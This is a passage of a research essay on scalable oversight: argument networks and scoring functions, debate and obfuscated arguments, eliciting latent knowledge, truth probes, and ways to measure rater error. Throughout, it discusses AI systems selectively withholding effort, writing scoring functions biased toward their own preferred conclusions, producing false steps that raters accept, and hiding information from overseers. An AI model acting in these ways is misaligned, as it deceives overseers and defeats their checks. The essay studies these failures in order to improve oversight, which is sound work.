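Making several systems compete for the same points partly addresses this problem, because a system that holds back on a request loses to one that doesn't. But at least one competitor has to prioritize the points over the conclusion, and systems with similar training might all hold back on the same claims. Operators could also plant a known loophole, such as a faulty template, and see whether the systems exploit it for both conclusions. That would show how hard the systems try when they have no preferred conclusion,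 but their effort may differ on other claims.

### Letting AI systems write the scoring function

People may not be able to write a scoring function with low wiggle-room themselves, so Barstad would let AI systems propose functions and reward them for low wiggle-room and wide reach. A system could cheat by proposing a function that gives high scores to arguments for the system's preferred conclusions and low scores to everything else, which would pass the test perfectly.

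To prevent this, people would restrict how the functions may be written, for example by limiting their length. A very short function has no room to reason for itself or to store a long list of favoured conclusions. It has to get its information by calling the rater predictors, whose own code doesn't count towards the limit.

Another is the fixed list of permitted questions, which Barstad would limit to perhaps 40 at most. Each question then has to reduce wiggle-room across many subjects to be worth including. A question aimed at one conclusion would waste a place on the list. An example is whether a step argues against P=NP, the unproven claim that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

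People can also limit the information each part of the function receives. The part that scores a step would not receive the rest of the network, and might receive only the step's template and the predicted answers about it. The part that combines these scores would receive neither the text of the steps nor the topic. If the network's conclusion can't be inferred from any part's inputs, no part can be designed to favour a particular conclusion. A rival can also challenge a function by writing a simpler one that gives the same verdict on nearly every claim. Where the two differ, the first designer may have built in an exception.

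These restrictions apply only to the scoring function. The predictor is far larger, and it does take the text of each step as input. If it overrates arguments for P=NP, the score will have the same bias, even if the scoring function is short and its questions are neutral.

### Repeating the test over the permitted functions

Restrictions may have gaps that their designers didn't notice, so Barstad would test them in the same way. An AI system gets two tasks:

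1. Write a permitted function with low wiggle-room under which an argument for P=NP can score highly.
2. Write another permitted function with low wiggle-room under which an argument for P≠NP can score highly.

If the system succeeds at both tasks, the restrictions are too loose, because whoever writes the function can choose the answer, even though each function might look reliable when tested alone. Barstad describes this as wiggle-room relative to the whole set of permitted functions.

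People might also be unsure how strict to make each restriction. They could define a range of acceptable restrictions, such as several length limits and several lists of questions, and repeat the test over every function that at least one of them allows. Barstad would look for patterns across these functions. If the restrictions work for the reasons he expects, the same conclusions should be able to score highly whichever function is used, and this overlap should grow as the restrictions get stricter.

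The higher levels are good at catching arbitrary bias but much worse at catching errors with a common source. If a function can secretly favour P=NP, a function of about the same length can probably favour P≠NP, and the disagreement between them reveals the bias. But every function in the set calls predictors of the same raters, so if those raters share a misconception, or the predictors share a bias, all the functions can agree on the same false conclusion. Making the functions stricter may make them agree even more closely.

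### How much a pass should raise confidence

The test is informative only if unreliable functions usually fail it. Suppose 20% of the candidate functions track the truth, in the sense that only true conclusions can score highly, and that all of these pass. If 10% of the others pass too, then out of every 100 candidates 20 good ones and 8 bad ones get through, and a function that passes has a 20/28, or 71%, chance of being good. If 50% of the others pass, 40 bad ones get through and the chance is only 33%. In general, if *t* is the share that track the truth and *f* is the share of the rest that pass,

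P(tracks truth | passes) = t / (t + (1 − t)f)

| Candidates that track the truth | Others that pass | Chance that a passing function tracks the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% |
| 20% | 1% | 96% |
| 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 2% | 1% | 67% |

Nobody knows any of these percentages. Barstad's restrictions are meant to reduce *f* by making it hard for a function to pass for the wrong reasons. Uneven effort increases *f*. Suppose only 10% of the bad functions really lack wiggle-room, but the AI systems fail to reveal the contradictions in 44% of the others. About half of all bad functions then pass, and the chance falls from 71% to 33%.

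Three independent searches that each miss 44% of the contradictions would together miss about 9%, bringing the chance back up to 58%. But if the systems are holding back for a shared reason, the second and third searches will miss the same contradictions as the first. Similarly, running the test on more claims will probably catch a function with a random fault eventually, but a function that consistently gives higher scores to one set of conclusions can pass every time.

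### Mistakes that never contradict each other

Barstad has discussed these problems with an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth. In the comments on *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023), the researcher objects that a scoring function can avoid rewarding contradictions and still reward falsehoods. Barstad agrees that low wiggle-room is necessary but not sufficient.

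He lists three ways for a function to have low wiggle-room. It may pick out the judgements that people reliably get right, it may be intelligent enough to reason its way to favoured conclusions, or it may have a bias written into it. The restrictions should make the last two difficult, so that only the first is practical. But the list omits shared human error. If raters consistently accept a false claim and reject its negation, even a short, unbiased function will have low wiggle-room on that claim and be wrong about it.

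Barstad's best answer is that a false belief about one thing usually has consequences for others, and capable systems would search for a consequence that contradicts something else the raters accept. For example, the problem with the false rule about 24 becomes clear when someone applies it to 12. He compares a function that misleads people only on selected topics to a bowl that is watertight except on Sunday afternoons, which should be harder to make than an ordinary watertight bowl. AI systems could also look for high-scoring arguments for conclusions that people can easily prove wrong, such as a false prediction of what a piece of code will output.

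This is persuasive in mathematics, where a false rule can be applied to endless cases and a single counterexample refutes it. It is much less persuasive for a claim such as "this AI system will behave well once it is more capable than its operators". A mistaken belief about that may have no consequence anyone can check today, and it might be consistent with the raters' other beliefs.

Experiments support the more modest claim that inconsistency can reveal errors when nobody knows the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested models on tasks where people can't easily check the answers. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 made forecasts in which sports records got worse over time, which a record can't do. A model making legal decisions granted bail to a defendant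 only after the researchers had added a felony to their criminal record.

In each case, a simple rule exposed a mistake in a model that might be better at the task than the tester. Passing such checks is weaker evidence that a model is right, because an engine that misjudges a certain kind of defence will probably misjudge its mirror image by the same amount, and its two evaluations will agree. Those models also hadn't been trained to pass the checks, whereas Barstad would reward AI systems for writing functions that pass his.

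Another commenter, on Barstad's own post, doubts that low wiggle-room is necessary, because people often have good arguments on both sides of a question, and an argument that moves someone without settling the question can still be useful. Barstad replies that he wants networks to consist almost entirely of firmer steps, as in a proof. A network could still express uncertainty by concluding that a claim is probably true, and the contradictory conclusion would be that it probably isn't. He concedes that he doesn't know how many subjects would allow arguments this firm.

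### Raters who lack the expertise

johnswentworth also objects that the proposal fails if the raters can't judge the steps correctly, and especially if they don't realise that they can't. He sees nothing in the design that would tell operators whether the raters' answers are right.

The objection is based on the post *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, which opens with a comedy sketch. A client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some transparent, and the expert can't make her understand why that is impossible. The post presents this as the default result when people outsource intellectual work they couldn't do themselves.

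The commenter Jonathan Paulson replies that people do this successfully all the time, because checking work is often easier than doing it. He gives the example of the iPhone, which no single person could design. johnswentworth thinks most successes have other explanations. Often the client could have done each part of the work, or is buying a standard product whose faults other experts would notice. He says patients are easily fooled by placebos, but doctors have at least some idea of what should work. That partly supports predicting the judgements of specialists instead of average people, though doing so helps little when an AI system's argument goes beyond what any specialist knows.

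Barstad plans to make up for the missing check by measuring wiggle-room and favouring raters who are hard to convince of contradictory claims. This requires only that some people are reliable about some steps, not that the average person or even the average expert is. But a rater who was consistently wrong would also accept no contradictions, and so would look like an expert.

johnswentworth asks, too, why restrictions written by people should help if those people don't understand what they are doing. Barstad replies that the higher-level tests would reveal whether the restrictions work. In the same thread, johnswentworth criticises a similar move by a different commenter, who had suggested handing over the job of checking as well. He says the client in the sketch should stop making plans "at increasingly high meta-levels" and go and draw some lines. The criticism applies to Barstad only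 in part. His higher levels can detect bad restrictions without anyone understanding them, provided that they fail in different directions. They can't supply knowledge that none of the raters has.

johnswentworth thinks the main problems lie in the assumption that people can solve a hard problem by dividing it into small pieces. His earlier post criticising this idea discusses an experiment by Ought, the organisation behind the work on slow judgements, in which people worked on parts of a larger problem in short turns. The results were disappointing. Barstad says that the outcome didn't surprise him, and that a much better one wouldn't have either.

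He gives several reasons why it matters less for argument networks:

- Raters only have to judge an argument that someone else has divided up, which may be much easier than solving a problem in pieces.
- They would have a whole sitting for each step, perhaps an hour, instead of about five minutes.
- The scoring function can rely on the people who are best at judging the subject.
- The process can be extremely inefficient, since predictors would give nearly all the verdicts.
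- The AI system needs to find only one argument that divides well.

The difference between judging and solving is the strongest of these, so experiments like Ought's can't rule the proposal out, though they don't support it either. Some ideas may take months of study to understand, and dividing an argument into steps doesn't help if a single step uses a concept that the rater can't learn in one sitting. Barstad suggests that an AI system could often avoid explaining a difficult idea. To establish Pythagoras' theorem, for instance, it could write a program that proves theorems and argue only that the program works. He accepts that he may be underestimating the difficulty and counts it among his main reasons for doubt.

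### Flaws that nobody can find

Research on debate has found that an argument's flaws can stay hidden even when it is divided into steps to expose them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which one of the smaller claims is false and neither debater knows which. If there are 100 claims, the honest debater can only guess which is false and will pick a sound one 99 times out of 100, so the judge will see nothing wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) adds that both debaters may know the argument contains a flaw and still be unable to find it with any practical amount of computation. It treats this as the main way debate could fail to reach the answer a full examination would give.

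An argument network has one advantage against obfuscated arguments, because the contradiction test doesn't require anyone to find the flaw. If an obfuscated argument for a false conclusion and an argument for the true one both score highly, operators learn that the scoring function is unreliable. They then know not to trust either score, although they still can't tell which conclusion is true. But if nobody can explain the truth in steps that raters would accept, no high-scoring argument contradicts the obfuscated one, and the false conclusion passes the test.

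A scoring function that multiplies the probabilities of an argument's steps would block a long obfuscated argument, but also a sound argument whose steps have the same probabilities.

Debate researchers have arrived at a similar compromise. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), an AI prover divides a problem into smaller ones, and an AI estimator gives a probability for each answer. The prover can then challenge those probabilities. The estimator can express doubt by lowering its estimates slightly, without having to locate a flaw. The paper proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with about as much computation as the prover uses, even when the prover's argument is obfuscated.

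The honest prover wins only with a stable argument, in which the probability of the conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of the parts change slightly. A long chain of steps that must all hold is unstable. An argument with 100 independent pieces of support, any 90 of which would be enough, is stable because its conclusion is still almost certain when each piece has a 1% chance of being wrong.

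The protocol rejects some true claims because they have no stable argument that a prover could find efficiently, so it can't distinguish them from false ones. In Barstad's terms, it gives up reach to reduce wiggle-room. Its guarantees are theoretical, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes obfuscated arguments as a major obstacle that the 2025 protocol avoids only for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions. A scoring function could test for similar stability by lowering every predicted probability a little and checking whether the conclusion's score falls sharply. This would also give some protection against small predictor errors, but none against a step that nearly every rater wrongly accepts.

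### Asking the right question

The remaining objection from johnswentworth is that nobody can check whether the system is asking the right questions. This could refer to the questions that the scoring function puts to predicted raters, such as whether a step follows its template. Barstad replies that he isn't sure which questions johnswentworth means and that he has an answer for every interpretation he can think of, but he doesn't go through them. His restrictions do address this interpretation, because people can write the questions themselves and a poor list will often show up as wiggle-room or a lack of reach.

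The post's author expects the main bottleneck to be users who don't know what they need, what to ask for, or whether their request makes sense. Suppose operators ask whether a new AI system will ever send data over the internet without permission. The argument that it won't scores 97%, the argument that it will scores 4%, and the system in fact never does. It could still be dangerous because it writes subtly faulty code for its users, which nobody thought to ask about. More accurate predictors and lower wiggle-room would make the answer to the original question more reliable, but they wouldn't help operators notice that they had asked the wrong question.

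## Checking the predictions against correct judgement

Even when operators ask the right question, a predictor that perfectly copies a mistaken rater will answer it wrongly. Suppose rater 17 is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and the predictor matches rater 17's answer on 95% of them. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the predictor's accuracy depends on where the mismatches fall. Out of every 100 questions:

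| Where the 5 mismatches fall | Both right | Only the predictor right | Predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on questions the rater gets right | 75 | 0 | 75% |
| Spread evenly over all questions | 76 | 1 | 77% |
| All on questions the rater gets wrong | 80 | 5 | 85% |

The predictor's accuracy can't differ from the rater's by more than the share of questions on which their judgements differ. If rater 17 is right on 80% of questions and the predictor matches rater 17 on 99% of them, the predictor's accuracy must lie between 79% and 81%. As its predictions improve, its accuracy therefore approaches rater 17's 80%, not 100%.

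The 85% case could happen if five of rater 17's twenty wrong answers are random slips and the predictor instead gives the answer rater 17 would normally give. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) cites a precedent, a 1970 study by Goldberg in which simple models trained to mimic experts' predictions were more accurate than the experts. But if rater 17 makes the same mistake every time, the predictor can avoid it only by predicting rater 17 incorrectly.

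All these figures describe ordinary questions, but training a policy on the predictions changes which questions come up. In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, evaluators were wrong about 58.5% of the trained model's answers. A predictor that always matched them would have been right about only 41.5%, which is worse than chance. If a policy learned to produce only false steps that rater 17 accepts, a predictor could match rater 17 on every step and be wrong every time.

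The gap matters less when the question is what people want. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. If the question is whether rater 17 finds an explanation helpful, their settled answer is the correct one. The rater can still be wrong about mathematical questions, such as whether 24 divides 12.

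### The diamond and the hacked camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, concerns a similar gap between the information an AI system has and the information it gives people. Suppose cameras film a diamond in a vault, and an AI system, here called the camera model, is excellent at predicting what they will show. A thief might steal the diamond and hack a camera so that it keeps showing the diamond. The camera model may represent the theft internally, because it has to account for the hack to predict the picture, but the picture it predicts looks normal.

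The camera model's developers want to find out what information the model has about the vault, so they train a reporter to answer questions about the vault based on the model's internal state. One possible reporter is a direct translator, which puts the model's information into terms people understand. Another is a human simulator, which predicts what the cameras will show and gives the answer a person would give after seeing it.

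| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it and hacked the camera | The diamond | Yes | No |

Training on human answers can't reliably produce the direct translator. When people can tell what happened, both reporters give the same right answer, so training doesn't favour either. When the hacked camera fools people, they label the diamond as present, so the human simulator fits the data better and log loss penalises the direct translator for giving the true answer.

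Developers could leave out of the training data every case in which people might have been fooled. Training would then no longer penalise honesty, but the two reporters would agree on all the remaining cases. Training might therefore find whichever reporter is simpler or faster to run, and more data of the same kind would not change that. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the organisation says it doesn't know how to do direct translation and is concerned that a simple search would find the human simulator instead.

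A rater predictor is a human simulator by design. Its task is to give a particular rater's answer, even if the model it is built on can do the arithmetic that shows the answer is wrong. Giving the correct answer instead would make its predictions less accurate, as it did for one of the clairvoyant models in Evans and colleagues' experiments.

The builders of a rater predictor at least know that they asked for a human simulator. But a scoring function may later treat "rater 17 would accept this step" as though it meant "this step is sound". Debate has the same problem if a model predicts the judge's verdict, because that model is also a human simulator.

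### Proposals for getting the truth instead

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for ways to train a direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The organisers tried to find a counterexample to each proposal, meaning a plausible way that training could still produce a bad reporter. A proposal could win by overcoming the counterexamples they had already listed, but they then described new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

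| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the camera model's internal state | The reporter uses that state like a dice roll to choose among stories that fit the picture |
| Reward answers that help another AI system do a task | The reporter hides useful information in its wording or in answers people can't check |
| Penalise large changes in the answer after small changes in the internal state | A small internal change, such as adding "not" to a sentence, can represent a large change in the world |
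| Penalise reporters that read a lot of the internal state | Predicting what a person would believe may require less of that state than finding the truth |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger camera models | A stronger model may start to predict in a new way that is harder to translate than to ignore |
| Require several reporters to agree | They may all be human simulators |

Another proposal was to detect a human simulator by its resemblance to a model known to predict human behaviour. A rater predictor could serve as the known model, so it might be useful even to someone who didn't trust its verdicts. The counterexample is a human simulator whose internal workings are scrambled, so that it gives the same answers but doesn't resemble the known model. If simulating people is much simpler than translating, even the scrambled simulator could be simpler than a direct translator.

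Another proposal resembles predicting a better-informed rater. Developers would collect answers from a series of increasingly careful judges, H(1) to H(N), and hope that a model trained on them would extrapolate to the truth. But the model might learn to imitate a later judge, H(M), who is more careful than any judge in the data but still misses some kinds of tampering. Telling the model which judge gave each answer might not help, because it could learn how the data were produced and then behave unpredictably when asked about a judge who could never have existed.

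These counterexamples are hypothetical, and a proposal that fails in the worst case could still work on the systems people actually build.

### Looking inside the model

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a later way to tell whether the diamond is still in the vault or only appears to be. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for signs that a model has made a familiar prediction by a different process than normal. If the camera model normally predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond is there, its internal activity should be different when it predicts that picture because the camera has been hacked.

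In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a way to test such methods. They fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt and answer normally otherwise. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

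The team measured performance with AUROC, the chance of ranking a random true statement above a random false one. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if a model scored 95% without Bob and 45% with him, the probe would score about 90% with him. On questions harder than its training questions, the probe recovered 75% of the gap. An anomaly detector could also flag the untruthful behaviour, with an AUROC of 0.95.

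This is encouraging for rater predictors, because a model that answers wrongly when given Bob's name is quite similar to one that answers wrongly when given the file on rater 17. If a probe indicates that a step is false while the predictor gives rater 17 a 95% chance of accepting it, operators have found a possible rater error without asking anyone. They could send that step to a specialist or refuse to count it.

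But the probe needs to work on questions unlike those used to train it. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that probes trained on only a few datasets may have learned accidental features of those datasets instead of truthfulness, but *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports reasonable generalisation from limited supervision. Researchers could measure the probe's mistakes in the experiments with Bob because they knew the right answers, which they could not do for a claim no human can verify. If developers also added the probe to a scoring function, training might teach the policy to produce false steps that the probe misses.

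### Waiting for the answer

The most direct way to measure rater error is to compare a rater's judgement with the correct answer once it is known. A rater can predict whether a program will crash before anyone runs it, or whether a technique will generalise before anyone tests it. Such questions are common in research, and differing expectations about them caused many of the disagreements in TASTE.

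Operators would record the rater's answer and the predicted answer to each question, then compare both with the actual outcome. This would reveal even the errors that the rater and the prediction share. With 400 resolved questions and a measured accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about four percentage points. The same data would show whether steps with a predicted 95% chance of acceptance are sound 95% of the time.

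Operators could avoid the wait by using old questions whose answers the rater doesn't know. But a language model's training data may include those answers, so a predictor built on the model might perform differently on new questions.

Questions that resolve quickly may also be easier than the ones operators care about most. Operators can find out in seconds whether a program crashes on a given input, but by the time they learn whether an AI system behaves well once it is more capable than they are, it may be too late to use the answer.

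### Grading raters against experts

When waiting for the correct answers isn't possible, experts can sometimes supply them. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. High-quality raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. They hired 475 people through the recruitment site Prolific to check the sentences using online research, and compared their answers with the high-quality raters' labels. An AI system with a search engine did the same task.

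| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One hired rater, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of the hired raters | 80.6% |
| AI system | 87.7% |

A perfect predictor of the majority's answers would therefore have been right 80.6% of the time, seven percentage points less than a model that tried to check the facts itself. Without the better labels, the team could not have known that imitating the raters would have been the worse use of an AI system on this task.

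The raters also improved with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, a typical rater was right 82.7% of the time. A predictor trained on the first round would have kept reproducing mistakes that many raters had stopped making.

In a separate round, the team tested whether the AI system could help people judge 280 sentences it was unsure about. Showing raters the system's search results and selected quotations, but not its conclusions, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the system was right. Where it was wrong, raters scored 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without, a difference too small to be reliable. When raters also saw the system's reasoning and judgements, their accuracy rose to 86% where the system was right, but was significantly lower than that of unaided raters where it was wrong.

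*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes this risk as over-reliance, in which a person given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Over-reliance also matters for a rater predictor's training data. If raters saw an AI system's verdict before answering, a model trained on their answers partly predicts that verdict. Its output might look like independent human judgement when it mostly reflects the AI system's verdict.

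Expert grading can measure how often non-experts are wrong and which kinds of help make them more accurate. It takes the experts' labels as correct, so it can't detect mistakes the experts share. Jain and colleagues expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI systems improve, and think there may already be no good way to get them for some subjects, such as moral reasoning.

### Choosing between a human and an AI rater

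Since people and AI systems make different mistakes, a program can choose whose answer to use for each item. Jain and colleagues ran their AI system 50 times on each sentence, discarded runs with badly formatted output, and took the most common verdict. They measured the system's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. If confidence was above 62%, they used the system's verdict, and otherwise the majority verdict of the human raters.

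This sent 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people. On those, the AI system was right 60.5% of the time and unaided people 71.3%. Using people's verdicts therefore gave about 30 more correct verdicts, which raised accuracy across all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people also had the search results and quotations, their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

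Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In the later round, unaided people and the AI system together reached 90.3%, and the quotations no longer helped significantly. The team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences it reported results on, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones.

An oversight system could similarly use an AI system's own judgement for some steps and rater 17's for others. But it would need an estimate of how likely rater 17 is to be right, which a rater predictor's confidence doesn't provide. The predictor might give a 99% probability that rater 17 will accept the false step about 24. Asking the real rater whenever the predictor's confidence is low reduces predictor error but doesn't correct the rater's mistake. Finding the steps on which rater 17 is unreliable requires past answers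 that someone has graded.

Routing can raise accuracy when people are better than the AI system on some identifiable group of items, as they were on those 280 sentences. It achieves little on questions that neither can answer reliably. If nobody has correct labels for such questions, operators also can't find out whether to trust the people or the AI system.

### Ruling out wrong answers

Specialists may be able to identify a wrong answer even when they don't know the right one. A cardiologist might be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without being able to say what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses judgements like these to estimate an AI system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

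Each question has *K* options, and a different specialist is responsible for each option. The method picks one specialist at random and asks whether their option is correct. If the specialist says no, the method checks whether the AI system also avoided that option. When *q* is the share of these questions on which it did, the estimated accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If a system answering four-option questions avoids the rejected option 95% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%. The estimate is lower than 95% because the system can avoid the rejected option and still choose one of the other two wrong answers. Each rejection is less informative than a correct answer, so at this accuracy an equally precise estimate requires about 3.4 times as many rejections as correct answers.

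Operators could use this method to test whether the conclusions a scoring function favours are right, on questions that cross several fields. It gives an average over many questions, and it depends on the specialists being right about the answers they reject. It doesn't help with a single yes-or-no proof step, because anyone who can rule out one answer already knows the other is right.

### What agreement between raters can prove

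Xu and colleagues try to avoid using correct answers. They derive limits on accuracy from how often human labels agree with each other and with a model's labels.

Two raters agree at least as often as they are both right. If one rater's being right never makes the other less likely to be right, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. Applying this to every pair of raters gives

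average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement)

The average includes each rater's agreement with themselves, which counts as 100%. Suppose ten raters are each right about 80% of yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes. Any two of them agree on 68% of questions, and the formula gives an upper limit of about 84% for their average accuracy. An operator who knew only the 68% agreement rate could conclude that the raters are wrong on at least 16% of questions on average.

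The formula sets a maximum but no minimum. If all ten raters made the same mistakes, they would always agree and the maximum would be 100%, however often they were wrong. Agreement between raters, like consistency between arguments, doesn't show that they are right.

The second limit is a minimum for the model's accuracy. Under certain conditions, the model is right at least as often as it agrees with the raters' combined answer. For yes-or-no questions, this requires the model to be right more than half the time when the combined answer is wrong. If the model's minimum is higher than the average rater's maximum, the model is more accurate than the average rater, and showing this doesn't require the correct answers.

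Xu and colleagues applied this to a test in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An approximate version of the first limit, which leaves out each rater's agreement with themselves, put the average annotator's accuracy at no more than 88%. One model agreed with the combined human labels 91.9% of the time. With 10,000 test items, the team calculated 99.99% confidence that the model was better than the average annotator, provided the assumptions held. For a model that classified short texts as positive or negative, the confidence was only 62%.

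A rater predictor doesn't meet the condition for the second limit, because it is meant to reproduce the rater's mistakes. In the example with 95% matching, the formula would give the predictor an accuracy of at least 95%, when its actual accuracy is at most 85%. The formula requires the predictor to get more than ten of the 20 questions that rater 17 gets wrong right, but it gets at most five. For a predictor that matched the rater on every question, the formula would give an accuracy of 100%, even though the predictor would be only as accurate as the rater.

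The condition is more plausible for a model that tries to find the truth independently, but a model trained on human labels may have learned the mistakes in them. Xu and colleagues could check their assumptions only on simple tasks with known answers, such as finding the most common colour in an image. The assumptions held on those tasks. To test the assumptions on other tasks, they recommend collecting a few correct labels where possible, but there would be no such labels for questions no human can verify.

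### Modelling what the rater believed

A rater may judge wrongly because of a false belief about what the AI system did, as when people thought the robot hand had grasped the ball. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating feedback as a judgement of the behaviour the rater believed they saw. If developers know that a rater believed the hand was holding the ball, they can learn from the feedback that grasping is good, without rewarding a hand that only hovers in front of the ball.

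In their theory, a person values a piece of behaviour by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight:

real value = Σ real strength of feature × weight

feedback = Σ believed strength of feature × weight

The weights represent what the person cares about. If developers know the feedback and what the person believed, they can try to solve for the weights, then apply them to what really happened.

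For example, suppose rater 17 values working code at +2 and a security flaw at −5, but the developers don't know these numbers. They show rater 17 a working program with a hidden security flaw. Rater 17 believes it has no flaw and gives it a score of 2. The developers can work out that rater 17 values working code at +2. But they can't learn how rater 17 values a flaw, however many similar programs they show, because rater 17 never believes that one is present.

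The developers then show a program with an obvious flaw to rater 17, who scores it −3. Working code is worth 2, so the flaw must be worth −5. They can now correct the first program's score from 2 to −3, even though rater 17 never noticed its flaw.

According to the paper's main theorem, the developers can recover the real values without ambiguity if every combination of features that can really occur can be formed by adding and scaling combinations that the person believes in for some observation. With only hidden flaws, the combination of working code and a flaw can't be formed this way. With the second program it can, because rater 17 then believes in that combination.

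The theorem assumes that the developers know the relevant features, how strongly each is actually present, how strongly the rater believes each is present, and the rater's exact numerical feedback. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can describe a person's beliefs so precisely. They show that a broader model can replace the exact one if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the exact one allows, and is itself unambiguous. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this.

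A rater predictor could help with part of this. Developers could ask rater 17 what they think a program does, as well as whether they approve of it, and train the predictor on both answers. They would still need another way to find out what the program really does. If their only source is an AI system whose reports they can't check, they face the problem of the diamond and the camera again.

The feature that matters in a proof is its correctness, which Lang and Forré give as an example of something a person may be unable to judge. If rater 17 accepts the false step about 24, their method could establish that rater 17 believed the step was correct and values correct proofs. To change the verdict, someone would still have to know that 12 is a counterexample.
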